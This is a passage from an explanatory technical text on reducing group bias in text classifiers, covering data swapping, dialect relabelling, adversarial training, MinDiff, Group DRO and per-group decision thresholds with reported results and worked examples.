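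Swapping is also hard in English when the sentences come from real documents. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues, 2025) compared plain swaps with a more careful method on web pages, news and Wikipedia articles. The careful method skips sentences about politics or history, where a swap could make a true statement false. A language model usually chooses the replacement word, and a further check rejects results that are ungrammatical or make no sense.

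The researchers measured imbalance as half the sum of the differences between each group's share of the mentions and an equal share, so 0 means all groups appear equally often. In the original text, 28% of the gendered terms were female, for a score of 0.216. For each method, one person judged 100 sentences, counting a decision as correct if the swap was sound or if the method rightly left the sentence alone.

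| What they balanced | Method | Sentences changed | Imbalance before | Imbalance after | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gender | Plain | 190,000 | 0.216 | 0.121 | 40% |
| Gender | Careful | 80,000 | 0.216 | 0.080 | 77% |
| Age | Plain | 18,000 | 0.355 | 0.054 | 23% |
| Age | Careful | 1,300 | 0.355 | 0.334 | 78% |
| Religion | Plain | 6,100 | 0.409 | 0.217 | 6% |
| Religion | Careful | 1,200 | 0.409 | 0.378 | 46% |

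For gender, the careful method was better in both respects. For age and religion, it changed too few sentences to reduce the imbalance much. Görge and colleagues explain that English sentences often contain "he" or "she" when gender is irrelevant, while writers usually mention age or religion only when it is relevant. Plain swaps of religious terms were almost always wrong, so a method developed for gender may not work on comments about Muslims or Jews.

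Good word lists also take human work. Görge and colleagues had a language model propose gendered terms and selected 324 pairs that occurred in their texts. A human reviewer kept 142 of them, rejecting "manager" as a male term because it can refer to anyone. For religion, "monk" was too ambiguous to stand for Buddhism, and "European" was only associated with Christianity.

More natural swaps do not necessarily make a classifier fairer. In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) swapped the gendered words in news commentary, then used a larger language model to rewrite each sentence with more context. They discarded the 30% of rewritten sentences about which the model they were training was most uncertain. In one test, the original BERT ranked meaningful sentences above meaningless ones 79.9% of the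 time. This fell to 68.4% after training on plain swaps, but only to 78.7% after training on the rewritten ones. When they trained the models further to predict occupations from *Bias in Bios*, however, the gap in true positive rates between men and women was about the same with either kind of swap.

Görge and colleagues also trained three generative language models on their gender-balanced text and got inconsistent results. On one bias test, where 0 is ideal, training on the careful swaps moved the largest model's score from −4.75 to −1.55, but training on similar text with no swaps moved it to −1.16. Such tests measure stereotypes in a language model rather than a classifier's errors, but this result shows why a trial of edited text needs a control model trained on the unedited version.

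### Dialect and wrong labels

Masking and swapping require a list of words to change. A dialect has no such list, because it shows in spelling, grammar and vocabulary throughout a text. Adding text does not correct the labels of harmless tweets that annotators marked as toxic.

Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) tested filtering, which discards training texts that may teach a model misleading shortcuts, in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*. They used 86,000 tweets and the language model RoBERTa. One filter, AFLite, repeatedly trains simple classifiers on parts of the data and discards tweets that most of them classify correctly, on the theory that a superficial clue reveals the label. Another trains a full model, records its confidence in each correct label during training and keeps the tweets that are hardest for it to classify. Each filter kept a third of the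 data.

They also tried relabelling. They gave GPT-3, a language model from 2020, four examples of African American English translated into the English more typical of white Americans, then used it to translate tweets in the same way. If a toxicity classifier labelled the translation of a "toxic" tweet non-toxic, they changed the original's label to match. They assumed that changing the dialect, unlike swapping identities, should not affect whether a tweet is toxic. The procedure changed 954 of the 8,260 toxic labels on tweets in African American English. They checked 50 of the changes by hand and agreed with 84% of them.

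The first two results columns give false positive rates. The last column compares how often the classifier flagged tweets by African American and white authors who had reported their own race.

| Training data | Tweets with a harmless minority mention | Tweets in African American English | Difference in flagging by author's race (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All tweets | 10.2% | 16.8% | 5.4 |
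| Random third | 9.3% | 16.7% | 5.0 |
| Third left by AFLite | 11.3% | 16.8% | 4.3 |
| Hardest third | 6.3% | 13.7% | 5.3 |
| All tweets, with some relabelled | – | 12.7% | 3.7 |

Keeping only the hardest tweets reduced false alarms on identity terms by nearly two-fifths and helped somewhat with dialect. But it hardly changed the difference between Black and white authors, so an improvement on text that a program assigns to a dialect may not help the people who write in that dialect. Filtering also leaves wrong labels on the tweets it keeps, and those tweets may be hard because their labels are wrong.

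Relabelling did better than filtering on both dialect measures, but about two-thirds of the difference between the two author groups remained. It changed only 12% of the toxic labels on tweets in the dialect, and it relied on classifiers trained on labels from the same biased dataset. The test labels also came from that dataset, so a model could be marked wrong for correctly classifying a harmless tweet as non-toxic. The comparison between author groups avoids this problem because it uses no toxicity labels, but it assumes that both groups write toxic tweets equally often.

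Zhou and colleagues warn against using their procedure in practice, since GPT-3 was probably trained on little African American English and may add toxic language. They recommend recruiting speakers of the dialect as annotators, which costs more than running a program but deals with the source of the errors.

### Learning from false alarms

Shrestha and Srinivasan (2025), in *Debiasing by obfuscating with 007-classifiers promotes fairness in multi-community settings*, describe a method that needs no list of identity terms and ignores which group a tweet belongs to. They first train a toxicity classifier and collect the harmless texts that it wrongly flags in a separate validation set. In each text, they find the word whose removal most affects a second classifier's confidence and replace it with a random word. They repeat this until the second classifier changes its decision. In one tweet,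 for example, "pineapple" replaced a swear word. They then add the altered texts to the training data as non-toxic examples and train the first classifier again.

The tweets in three datasets were sorted by estimated dialect into African American, Hispanic, Asian and white groups. For each classifier, the groups with clearly higher false positive rates counted as minorities. Bias was measured as the average false positive rate for those groups minus the average for the rest.

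For comparison, they ran four other pre-processing methods on a small neural network. Preferential sampling removes or duplicates texts according to their group, label and toxicity score. Differential Tweetment does something similar but also uses how strongly a tweet resembles the dialect. SMOTE, designed for unbalanced classes, creates artificial examples between the vectors of similar texts. The fourth, which they call counterfactual data augmentation, adds the false positives unchanged but labels them toxic. Because it changes the label rather than the identity, its poor results aren't evidence against identity swapping.

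The table gives selected results for one dataset of about 99,000 tweets, calculated from the percentage changes that Shrestha and Srinivasan report. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are toxic with the share of toxic texts that the classifier flags. The F1 scores here are averages over the toxic and non-toxic classes.

| Method | False positive rate, majority groups | False positive rate, minority groups | Gap (points) | F1, minority groups |
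|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 2.1% | 16.4% | 14.3 | 0.90 |
| Preferential sampling | 5.3% | 12.4% | 7.1 | 0.79 |
| Differential Tweetment | 1.0% | 9.0% | 8.0 | 0.80 |
| SMOTE | 51% | 59% | 8.1 | 0.73 |
| False positives labelled toxic | 3.2% | 20.2% | 16.9 | 0.90 |
| Altered false positives | 1.7% | 14.3% | 12.6 | 0.90 |

SMOTE narrowed the gap by making the classifier flag more than half of everyone's harmless tweets. Altering the false positives reduced errors for both sets of groups and barely affected F1, but it closed only 12% of the gap. Across the three datasets, the reduction ranged from 6% to 14%. Many of the replaced words were swear words, so the classifier may not have learned from the new examples that people also swear in harmless tweets.

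Shrestha and Srinivasan count a method as successful if it narrows the gap by at least 4%, does not raise any false positive rate and lowers F1 by no more than 5%. All 12 of their own runs on the small network passed, compared with one of the 23 runs of the other methods. Whether a method passes depends heavily on the F1 limit. Differential Tweetment nearly halved the gap and lowered false positive rates for both sets of groups, but it failed on this dataset because it lowered F1 too much. A website's operators might accept that loss if they care most about avoiding wrongly deleted comments.

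With BERT and three similar language models, 36 of the 48 runs passed, and the method was least reliable on the largest model. The researchers did not test the other four methods on these models, so their advantage has been shown only on the small network.

### Text written by a language model

Generating text avoids both the shortage of harmless examples and the awkwardness of swaps, but a language model may reproduce its own stereotypes in the new data. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tested this in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. They trained it on 27,752 biographies from *Bias in Bios*, balanced by occupation but not by gender. The model then wrote new biographies, either by continuing the first 30 tokens (words or parts of words) of a real one or by following three real examples. They trained the model on its own output and repeated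 the process for five rounds. In a variant, each round began with a fresh copy of the model, so only the text carried over.

To measure bias, the researchers asked the model to choose between a person's real occupation and a similar one, such as nurse and physician. The table shows the gap in true positive rates between men and women, combined across occupations as in earlier studies.

| Training text | Human text only | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
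|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Continuations, same model throughout | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.9 | 19.4 |
| New biographies, same model throughout | 13.2 | 16.4 | 15.6 | 13.5 |
| Continuations, fresh model each round | 13.2 | 17.5 | 14.2 | 17.9 |
| New biographies, fresh model each round | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 18.9 |

The gap grew by 2.7 to 4.3 points in the first round in all four settings. It did not grow steadily after that, and in one setting it fell almost back to where it began, while accuracy dropped from 80% to 72%. When the researchers instead kept training the model on the human biographies, the gap stayed between 11.3 and 13.2 points, so repeated training alone does not explain the increase.

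Some single occupations changed much more than the combined figure suggests. With continuations and the same model throughout, the gap in recognising attorneys, which favoured men, grew from 20.5 to 49 points, and the gap for nurses, which favoured women, grew from 9 to 43 points. Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a language model predicts text, improved on each round's training data, so monitoring it alone would not have revealed these changes.

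Proskurina and colleagues trained a small model on its own unfiltered text, which is a harsher test than asking a stronger model once for harmless comments about a neglected group. Their results do not rule out such targeted additions, but they do mean that an engineer who adds generated text should use human-written text to measure the gap between groups again after training.

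## How does changing the training objective work?

Even after pre-processing, the loss measures only how well a classifier's scores match the labels. Most in-processing methods add a second term to it:

L = L_task + λ L_unfair

L_task is the ordinary loss, L_unfair is a penalty that grows as the model treats groups more differently, and λ (lambda) is a number the engineer chooses. With λ at 0, training produces the base classifier, as Shen and colleagues point out. As λ rises, training reduces the penalty further but fits the labels less well. Garg and colleagues' penalty on score differences within counterfactual pairs also has this form.

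Training lowers a loss by following its gradient, which shows how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. An error rate has no useful gradient, because a tiny change in the parameters usually leaves every decision the same. The penalty must therefore use something that changes smoothly, such as the scores, the losses or the encoder's vectors.

*Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching* (Prost, Qian and colleagues, 2019) varied the penalty strength λ in a small network that used census records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. The first penalty was on the correlation between a person's sex and the score. Raising λ reduced the gap in false positive rates between men and women from 0.14 to 0.02, but accuracy fell from 85% to 65%. With a different penalty, MinDiff, the gap fell below 0.01 while accuracy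 stayed above 83%. The loss of accuracy therefore depends on the kind of penalty as well as its strength.

### Training against a group predictor

Adversarial training adds a third part to the encoder and the classifier. This part, the adversary, tries to predict the group from the encoder's vectors. Each training step works as follows:

1. The encoder turns a batch of texts into vectors.
2. From these vectors, the classifier predicts the labels and the adversary predicts the groups.
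3. The software adjusts the classifier and the adversary so that each makes better predictions.
4. It adjusts the encoder to lower the classifier's loss and raise the adversary's.

The last step uses a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. This layer passes the vectors forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back. In the general formula, L_unfair is the negative of the adversary's loss. If one number in the vectors is high for tweets in African American English, the adversary learns to rely on it, and the reversed gradient then pushes the encoder to stop producing it. Engineers discard the adversary after training, so the finished classifier is group-blind, meaning it makes decisions without receiving a group label.

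An encoder can retain information about an attribute such as dialect even when the adversary predicts it no better than chance. Elazar and Goldberg trained a sentiment classifier on balanced tweets until the adversary's accuracy in predicting dialect was 49.0%. They then froze the encoder and trained a new network, with the same design as the adversary, on its vectors. The new network predicted dialect with 56.0% accuracy, and with 59.7% accuracy on tweets that the encoder had not seen in training. Without adversarial training, the figure had been 64.5%, so the method removed only some of the information.

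One likely reason is that the adversary learns from vectors that keep changing. The encoder is trained against only the current adversary, while a new network can train on fixed vectors for as long as necessary. Elazar and Goldberg also found that tweets whose dialect remained recognisable tended to contain rarer words. These words appear in few training steps, so their vectors may change too little to lose their association with a dialect.

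Several adversaries may detect clues that a single one misses. With five, each starting from different random parameters, the new network's accuracy fell to 54.8%. But with two it was 57.4%, slightly worse than with one, and with ten the sentiment classifier could not be trained. *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2020) also reports that five adversaries left significantly less recoverable bias than one when the vectors had at least 512 dimensions. That bias came from misleading clues in one of two sentences being compared and was unrelated to social groups.

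Adversaries that differ only in their starting parameters tend to learn the same clues. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, therefore added a second penalty, which applies to the adversaries themselves:

L_diff = λ_diff Σ_{i≠j} ‖hᵢᵀhⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ stands for the internal vectors that adversary i calculates for a batch of texts. The penalty is zero when the vectors of different adversaries do not overlap, so one adversary might rely on spelling and another on grammar. On the skewed Moji tweets, three adversaries with this penalty reduced the TPR gap from 31.8 to 8.4 points, compared with to 12.0 for three ordinary adversaries and to 13.0 for one. Accuracy rose from 71.6% to 74.5%, probably partly because the test tweets are balanced, unlike the training tweets.

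### Removing the target's identity

In toxicity detection, it can help to know that a comment mentions a group, even if the particular group should not matter. Schäfer, Heid and Klinger (2024), in *Hierarchical Adversarial Correction to Mitigate Identity Term Bias in Toxicity Detection*, separate three levels of information. "I hate muslims" mentions some group, the group is a religious one, and the religion is Islam. They gave BERT a predictor for each level, with its own λ. The encoder's parameters θ change by

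θ ← θ − ε(∇J_toxicity − λ₁∇J_mention − λ₂∇J_class − λ₃∇J_identity)

where ε is the size of the step, each J is a loss and ∇ marks its gradient. A positive λ makes the predictor an adversary, while a negative one trains the encoder to help it. In one version, λ₁ was −1 and the other two were 0.25. This encouraged the vectors to keep the fact that a comment mentions a group but lose which group it is.

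After training on 100,000 comments from Civil Comments, the corrected models had toxicity F1 scores of 0.63 or 0.64, compared with 0.64 for the base classifier. Masking the words most strongly associated with identities lowered the score to 0.55. The researchers then removed every comment about religion from the training data and tested the models on comments about religion. The base classifier scored 0.57. An adversary for the specific identity raised this to 0.59 and the version with three levels to 0.58, but an adversary for only the mention of a group left it at 0.57.

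These gains are small and could be due to chance, since Schäfer and colleagues trained each model only once. The base encoder's vectors also contained little information about specific identities to remove. The predictor for 24 identities had an average F1 of only 0.07 on those vectors, which fell to 0.05 with an adversary for identity alone. An F1 score for all comments about religion does not measure how often the classifier flags harmless comments about Muslims, so the experiment is better evidence about unfamiliar targets than about equal error rates.

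### Does removing group information make decisions fair?

If the encoder's vectors have the same distribution for every group, so do any decisions based only on them. *FairNVT* (Tang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) sets out the proof that this condition, written Z ⊥ A for vector Z and group A, is enough for demographic parity. For equalized odds, the paper points to a stronger condition that is also sufficient, in which the vectors are independent of group among texts with the same true label Y (Z ⊥ A | Y).

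The website in the earlier example shows why the difference matters. Suppose its encoder removes all information about whether a comment mentions the group, and the classifier flags 12.5% of comments whether or not they mention it. It then flags 125 of the 1,000 comments that mention the group. Because 300 of those 1,000 are toxic, its true positive rate for comments that mention the group can be at most 42%, while its rate for the other comments could still be 80%. Removing the information has made the classifier miss most of the toxic comments that mention the group.

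Balanced data does not guarantee equal true positive rates. Suppose half the tweets in each of two dialects are happy, and a classifier gets every tweet right in the first dialect and wrong in the second. It labels half of each set happy, so dialect can't be inferred from its decisions, but its true positive rate is 100% for the first dialect and 0% for the second.

Decisions can also become fairer while the group remains easy to detect in the vectors. Han and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers to predict dialect from their sentiment models' vectors and from the models' final scores. They compared adversarial training with iterative null-space projection, which repeatedly finds and removes a direction in the vectors that predicts the group.

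| Method | Dialect predicted from vectors | Dialect predicted from final scores | TPR gap (points) | FPR gap (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 85.6% | 70.1% | 31.8 | 48.4 |
| Null-space projection | 66.6% | 66.2% | 25.1 | 40.7 |
| One adversary | 84.3% | 61.5% | 13.0 | 28.6 |
| Three diverse adversaries | 84.5% | 61.1% | 8.4 | 24.7 |

Projection removed far more dialect information from the vectors than the adversaries did, but left much larger gaps in the error rates. The adversaries barely changed how well the linear classifier could predict dialect from the vectors, but the sentiment classifier seems to have used that information less. Testing the vectors with a linear classifier favours projection, because projection removes exactly the kind of information that such a classifier can find. An engineer who wants equal error rates has to measure those rates, since neither a failed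 adversary nor a failed attempt to recover the group shows that they are equal.

Giving the adversary each text's true label as well as its vector brings the method closer to equalized odds. The adversary can then detect differences between groups among texts with the same label. Shen and colleagues include this variant in *fairlib*.

### Matching the scores of benign texts

MinDiff compares the model's scores, rather than the vectors, within one class. For a toxicity classifier, Prost and colleagues would penalise any difference between the score distributions of benign texts that mention the group and other benign texts. If the distributions are identical, both sets have the same false positive rate at every threshold, as *Toward Fairness via Maximum Mean Discrepancy Regularization on Logits Space* (2024) shows. Matching the distributions for toxic texts as well gives equalized odds. A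 website could then change its threshold and the error rates would stay equal.

The measure of difference is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares scores in pairs. For two scores s and t, MinDiff calculates their similarity as

k(s, t) = exp(−(s − t)² / l²)

This is 1 for equal scores and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The length l determines how quickly it falls. The penalty is then

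MMD = (average similarity within set 1) + (average similarity within set 2) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets)

Suppose two benign comments without an identity mention score 0.1 and 0.2, and two that mention the group score 0.3 and 0.4. With l = 0.1, the value used in the census experiment, scores 0.1 apart have a similarity of 0.37. The average similarity within each set is 0.684, including each score's comparison with itself. The average between the sets is 0.101, so the MMD is 0.684 + 0.684 − 2 × 0.101 = 1.17. The table adds three other invented cases.

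| Scores, no identity | Scores, group mentioned | Difference in averages | MMD |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 0.1, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.17 |
| 0.1, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.49 |
| 0.1, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2, 0.3 | 0.1, 0.4 | 0 | 0.80 |

In the last row, the averages are equal, so a correlation penalty would be zero. But a threshold of 0.35 would flag one of the two comments that mention the group and neither of the two that don't. MMD detects this difference, which may explain why MinDiff did better than the correlation penalty on the census data.

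Prost and colleagues also tested both penalties on a classifier in a large production system, where a positive decision was bad for the user. With the correlation penalty, the false positive rate for the protected group was 5.22 times that of the majority. With MMD, it was still 2.82 times as high, but this was a large improvement and did not hurt performance on the main task.

MinDiff needs group labels for only some of the training texts and none when the classifier is in use. This suits Civil Comments, where only a quarter of the comments have identity labels. With more than two groups, engineers can match each group's scores to the overall distribution. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) extends this method to overlapping groups, such as comments that mention both women and Muslims.

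### Concentrating on the worst-served group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group the model currently handles worst. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, write the goal as

minimise over θ: max_g L_g(θ)

where L_g is the average loss for group g. In their experiments, a "group" is a combination of a label and another feature, so benign comments that mention an identity would form one group. As with MinDiff, engineers need the group labels only for training.

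Switching abruptly from one worst group to another would make training erratic, so the algorithm gives each group a weight q_g and adjusts the weights gradually. At each step, it multiplies q_g by exp(ηL_g), where η (eta) sets how fast the weights change, and rescales the weights so they add up to 1. It then adjusts the model to lower the weighted sum of the losses, Σ q_g L_g. The table shows two steps with invented losses, using η = 1 to make the changes easy to see.

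| Group | Starting weight | First loss | New weight | Second loss | New weight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Toxic, group mentioned | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.9 | 0.30 |
| Benign, group mentioned | 0.25 | 1.2 | 0.43 | 0.7 | 0.45 |
| Toxic, no identity | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.19 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| Benign, no identity | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.2 | 0.09 |

In the first step, benign comments that mention the group have the highest loss. Multiplying their weight by e^1.2 gives 0.83, and dividing by the total for all four groups, 1.93, gives 0.43. The model then improves on these comments but misses more abuse that mentions the group, so in the second step the weight of toxic comments with a mention rises from 0.24 to 0.30. Benign comments without an identity mention end with 9% of the weight, compared with 82% in ordinary training on the website's data. These weights change in response to the model's current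 errors, unlike the fixed weights of pre-processing.

Group DRO can still leave a gap between groups because it lowers the highest loss but has no term that requires the losses to be equal. A group with inherently ambiguous texts or many wrong labels may also keep the highest loss and receive most of the weight. This would fit the sharp fall in Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Civil Comments when researchers corrupted 30% of the labels.

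### When the training data shows no gap

Large networks can fit nearly all their training texts, which leaves Group DRO with little to correct. Sagawa and colleagues trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" were a misleading sign of contradiction. After long training, even the worst group's accuracy was about 99% on the training data. On new sentences, it was 66.4% with Group DRO and 65.7% with ordinary training.

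The researchers then stopped training early, before the model had fitted the data so closely. With early stopping, group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 77.7%, compared with 66.0% for ordinary training, but its average accuracy was slightly lower (81.4% compared with 82.8%). A stronger L2 penalty worked well for their image classifiers but did not help BERT.

*Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime* (Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues, 2022) tested MinDiff on photographs of birds and celebrities and found the same weakness. MinDiff made small networks fairer but had almost no effect on large ones. Once a network fits its training data almost perfectly, the scores within each class are nearly the same for every group. MinDiff's penalty is then close to zero, even if the network will treat the groups differently on new examples.

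Early stopping, L2 penalties and flooding all helped. Flooding keeps the task loss from settling at zero by replacing it with |L_task − b| + b, where b is a small number. When L_task falls below b, training pushes it back up, so the MinDiff penalty can continue to act. With these remedies, the large networks became fairer than the small ones. All the tests were on images, but the results for BERT suggest that text classifiers have the same problem.

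### Penalties on loss gaps and identity words

A loss-gap penalty penalizes differences in how well the model fits each group's texts within a class. One version adds λ Σ_y Σ_g |L_{y,g} − L_y| to the task loss, where L_{y,g} is the average loss for group g's texts with label y, and L_y is the average for all texts with that label. With the first losses in the Group DRO example, the penalty for the benign class would be 1.1. Shen and colleagues include a method of this kind in *fairlib*, along with FairBatch, which reduces loss gaps by changing how often each group's texts appear in the training batches. A model can shrink such a gap by getting worse on the group it previously fit well, so every group's error rates need checking.

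Explanation-based regularisation penalises a model for relying on identity words. Explanation methods give each word in a text a number for its contribution to the model's score. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) trained BERT and RoBERTa to classify hate speech with the loss L_task + αL_debias, where L_debias is the average contribution of words such as "black" or "Muslim" and α has the same role as λ. They used two sets of online comments and excluded comments with slurs against the groups. For each explanation method, they tried five values of α and chose the one that best balanced accuracy and fairness on separate validation data. They averaged the results over three runs.

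The penalty consistently narrowed the gap in false negative rates for race, gender and religion. With Integrated Gradients, an explanation method, the gap between comments mentioning Black people and those mentioning white people fell from 8.9 to 2.1 points, while accuracy fell from 79.0% to 78.0%. But the gap in false positive rates grew from 1.0 to 3.3 points, even in models chosen to keep that gap small. Website moderators worried about wrongly deleting comments might therefore prefer the base classifier.

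The list of identity words doesn't have to be complete. For gender, Wang and colleagues got only slightly worse results when they penalised a handful of pronouns instead of 222 words for each gender. But a low reliance score after training is weak evidence of fairness, because the model was trained to lower that score. For example, attention-based explanations became much worse at identifying biased predictions after training, especially in models trained with attention-based penalties. Measuring how the classifier's score changes when a word is hidden remained a useful test.

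### Where the methods fit and what they cost

Engineers can add a penalty on scores or vectors to the objective of any network trained with gradients. The penalty is calculated from only the scores or vectors and the labels, so the same one can be used with an old recurrent network, BERT or an image classifier. Engineers do need access to the model's parameters and enough computing power to retrain it. They can reduce the computing power needed by freezing the encoder and training small added layers called adapters. In an image version of *FairNVT*, Tang and colleagues trained about 6% as many parameters as the full model contains. They also used the method with a frozen BERT on *Bias in Bios*, where the gap in predicted occupations between men and women fell from 2.0 to 1.6 points. That gap measures demographic parity, so it does not show whether the error rates became more equal.

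Choosing λ takes repeated training, since every value needs a new run and a setting that works on one dataset may fail on another. For a single adversary on Moji, Han and colleagues found that both error gaps shrank as λ rose from 0.01 to about 1, but values above about 16 could make the model more biased. In earlier work by Elazar and Goldberg, a sentiment classifier trained at λ = 5 never did better than chance. MinDiff has a second setting, the length l in its similarity formula. Prost and colleagues found that it worked best between about 0.1 and 0.5, and that smaller values reduced accuracy.

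Small groups are also a problem because training software calculates the penalty from one batch of texts at a time. On the website, benign comments that mention the group make up 6.4% of the data. A random batch of 128 comments contains about eight of them, and one in eight batches of 32 contains none. If only 70 of the 11,000 comments were benign mentions of the group, 44% of 128-comment batches would contain none. An engineer can build batches with a fixed number of comments from each group, but the same few comments will then repeat often.

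Veldanda and colleagues found that MinDiff was very sensitive to batch size in small networks. In *FairNVT*, reducing the batch size from 256 to 64 hardly mattered when the two groups of photographs were similar in size. When one group made up 77% of the data, the same reduction noticeably lowered accuracy and improved the fairness measures. Tang and colleagues attribute at least some of that improvement to predictions moving closer to random guessing.

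None of these methods can change a classifier that an engineer can use only through a commercial service. They also can't change a language model that classifies texts from a prompt alone, since MinDiff requires fine-tuning, as *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions* (2024) notes.

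## How does adjusting a trained classifier work?

An engineer who cannot retrain a classifier can still change how its scores are turned into decisions. The simplest form of post-processing gives each group its own threshold. For instance, a website might flag comments that mention a particular group only if they score above 0.7, and all other comments if they score above 0.5.

### A threshold for each group

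*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) gives a method for choosing such thresholds. The engineer needs a sample of texts with scores, true labels and group labels. For each group, the engineer plots the TPR against the FPR at every possible threshold to get the group's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve runs from (0, 0), where the classifier flags nothing, to (1, 1), where it flags everything. A shared threshold usually puts two groups at different points on their curves, while separate thresholds let the engineer choose the point for each group.

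Equal opportunity requires only one error rate to match, so one ordinary threshold per group is enough. Suppose the website in the earlier example raises its threshold for comments that mention the group until their FPR falls from 0.20 to 0.05, the same as for other comments. Their TPR falls from 0.85 to 0.60. The website now flags 105 fewer benign comments but misses 75 more toxic ones, so it makes fewer errors in total. However, the larger of the two gaps between the groups grows from 0.15 (in FPR) to 0.20 (in TPR), because the classifier now misses much more of the abuse that mentions the group.

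Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, and fixed thresholds can achieve this only where the two curves meet. The curves may meet only at the ends, where the classifier flags nothing or everything. Hardt and colleagues therefore allow random decisions, which can bring a group to any point between its curve and the diagonal that represents guessing. They use two thresholds for such a group. The classifier flags every text above the higher threshold and none below the lower one, and picks at random which of the texts in between to flag.

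The website could do something similar for comments without an identity mention. It would follow the classifier's decision with probability 0.733 and otherwise ignore it and flag 5% of comments at random. The rates for these comments would then match those for comments that mention the group:

TPR = 0.733 × 0.80 + 0.267 × 0.05 = 0.60

FPR = 0.733 × 0.05 + 0.267 × 0.05 = 0.05

| | TPR: group mentioned / no identity | FPR: group mentioned / no identity | Toxic comments missed | Benign comments flagged |
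|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One threshold | 0.85 / 0.80 | 0.20 / 0.05 | 245 | 590 |
| Higher threshold for mentions | 0.60 / 0.80 | 0.05 / 0.05 | 320 | 485 |
| Higher threshold for mentions, some random decisions for the rest | 0.60 / 0.60 | 0.05 / 0.05 | 520 | 485 |

This solution is feasible but not optimal. To find the optimum, an engineer needs both complete ROC curves and a weight for each kind of error, and then looks for the point with the lowest total weighted error that both groups can reach. A slightly lower threshold for mentions might catch much more abuse with only a few extra false alarms, in which case performance on the other group would not have to fall as much.

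The method also works on a classifier that gives only yes-or-no decisions, but much less well. Without scores, the website can reduce false alarms for the group only by ignoring some flags at random. To lower the FPR from 0.20 to 0.05, it would have to ignore three-quarters of them, leaving a TPR of 0.21. If both kinds of error count equally, the best way to satisfy equalized odds with these decisions is to flag nothing, which produces 1,300 errors, compared with 1,005 for the solution with scores.

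### Making one group worse off

The random decisions in the example make the website miss 200 more toxic comments that mention no identity, without benefiting anyone mentioned in the other comments. Philosophers call this kind of equality levelling down, and it is a serious objection to enforcing equalized odds after training. The change also affects how likely a flagged comment is to be toxic. With one threshold, about 64% of flagged comments in each group were toxic. After the change, 84% of flagged comments that mention the group are toxic, compared with 57% of the rest.

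Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that the worst-served group limits the result, but they see an advantage in this. A company that must satisfy equalized odds cannot profit from a classifier that works well only for the majority, so it has a reason to collect better data on the other groups. Any improvement for the worst-served group lets the company make better decisions for everyone.

That incentive works best when the company itself suffers from its errors, as a bank does when it loses money by misjudging loans. On a website, much of the harm from missed abuse falls on the people who read it. The website could instead equalise only the FPR, which does not require random decisions, and work on the classifier's lower TPR for the group separately. It could also tolerate a small gap in both rates. Strict equality is therefore easier to justify as a way to encourage improvements to the model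 than as a permanent setting.

Group thresholds also inherit any errors in the labels, such as harmless dialect marked as toxic. The method uses only scores, labels and groups, so it cannot show why scores differ between groups. Hardt and colleagues prove that an unfair proxy for the group can produce the same statistics as a legitimate predictor that differs between groups.

### Tests on toxicity classifiers

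Baldini and colleagues tested post-processing on 14 fine-tuned language models with 12 million to 400 million parameters. They used two datasets: a version of Civil Comments, and HateXplain, which is a smaller set of posts from Twitter and the social network Gab. They compared texts that mentioned religion, race or gender with texts that did not, using the larger of the TPR and FPR gaps between the two groups.

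Baldini and colleagues applied Hardt and colleagues' method to the models' yes-or-no decisions. It reduced the gap considerably but lowered accuracy somewhat, and it gives only one solution per model. The Fair Score Transformer, a method from 2020, can give several. It changes the scores as little as possible while keeping the average scores of toxic texts similar across groups, and does the same for benign texts. A setting, ε, limits the remaining difference. The researchers tried many combinations of ε and the final threshold and kept those with the best trade-offs.

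Moving a single threshold for everyone, without changing the scores, sometimes helped on Civil Comments but was ineffective on HateXplain, and the Fair Score Transformer generally gave better trade-offs. In one case, on comments about religion, post-processing halved the gap while reducing accuracy by only 2%. The methods ran in seconds or minutes on a laptop. However, most of the published trade-off curves come from the data used for tuning, so they may make the methods look somewhat better than they are.

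The table shows the gaps for BERT on Civil Comments. The researchers adjusted the scores for each broad topic and then checked the groups within it.

| Comments that mention | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Any religion | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Christians | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Jews | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Muslims | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Any race | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Black people | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| White people | 0.12 | 0.11 |
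| Any gender | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Women | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Men | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| LGBT people | 0.15 | 0.15 |

No group's gap grew, but the gap for comments about LGBT people did not shrink. The average gap for a broad topic can therefore shrink even when the gap for the group that prompted the concern does not.

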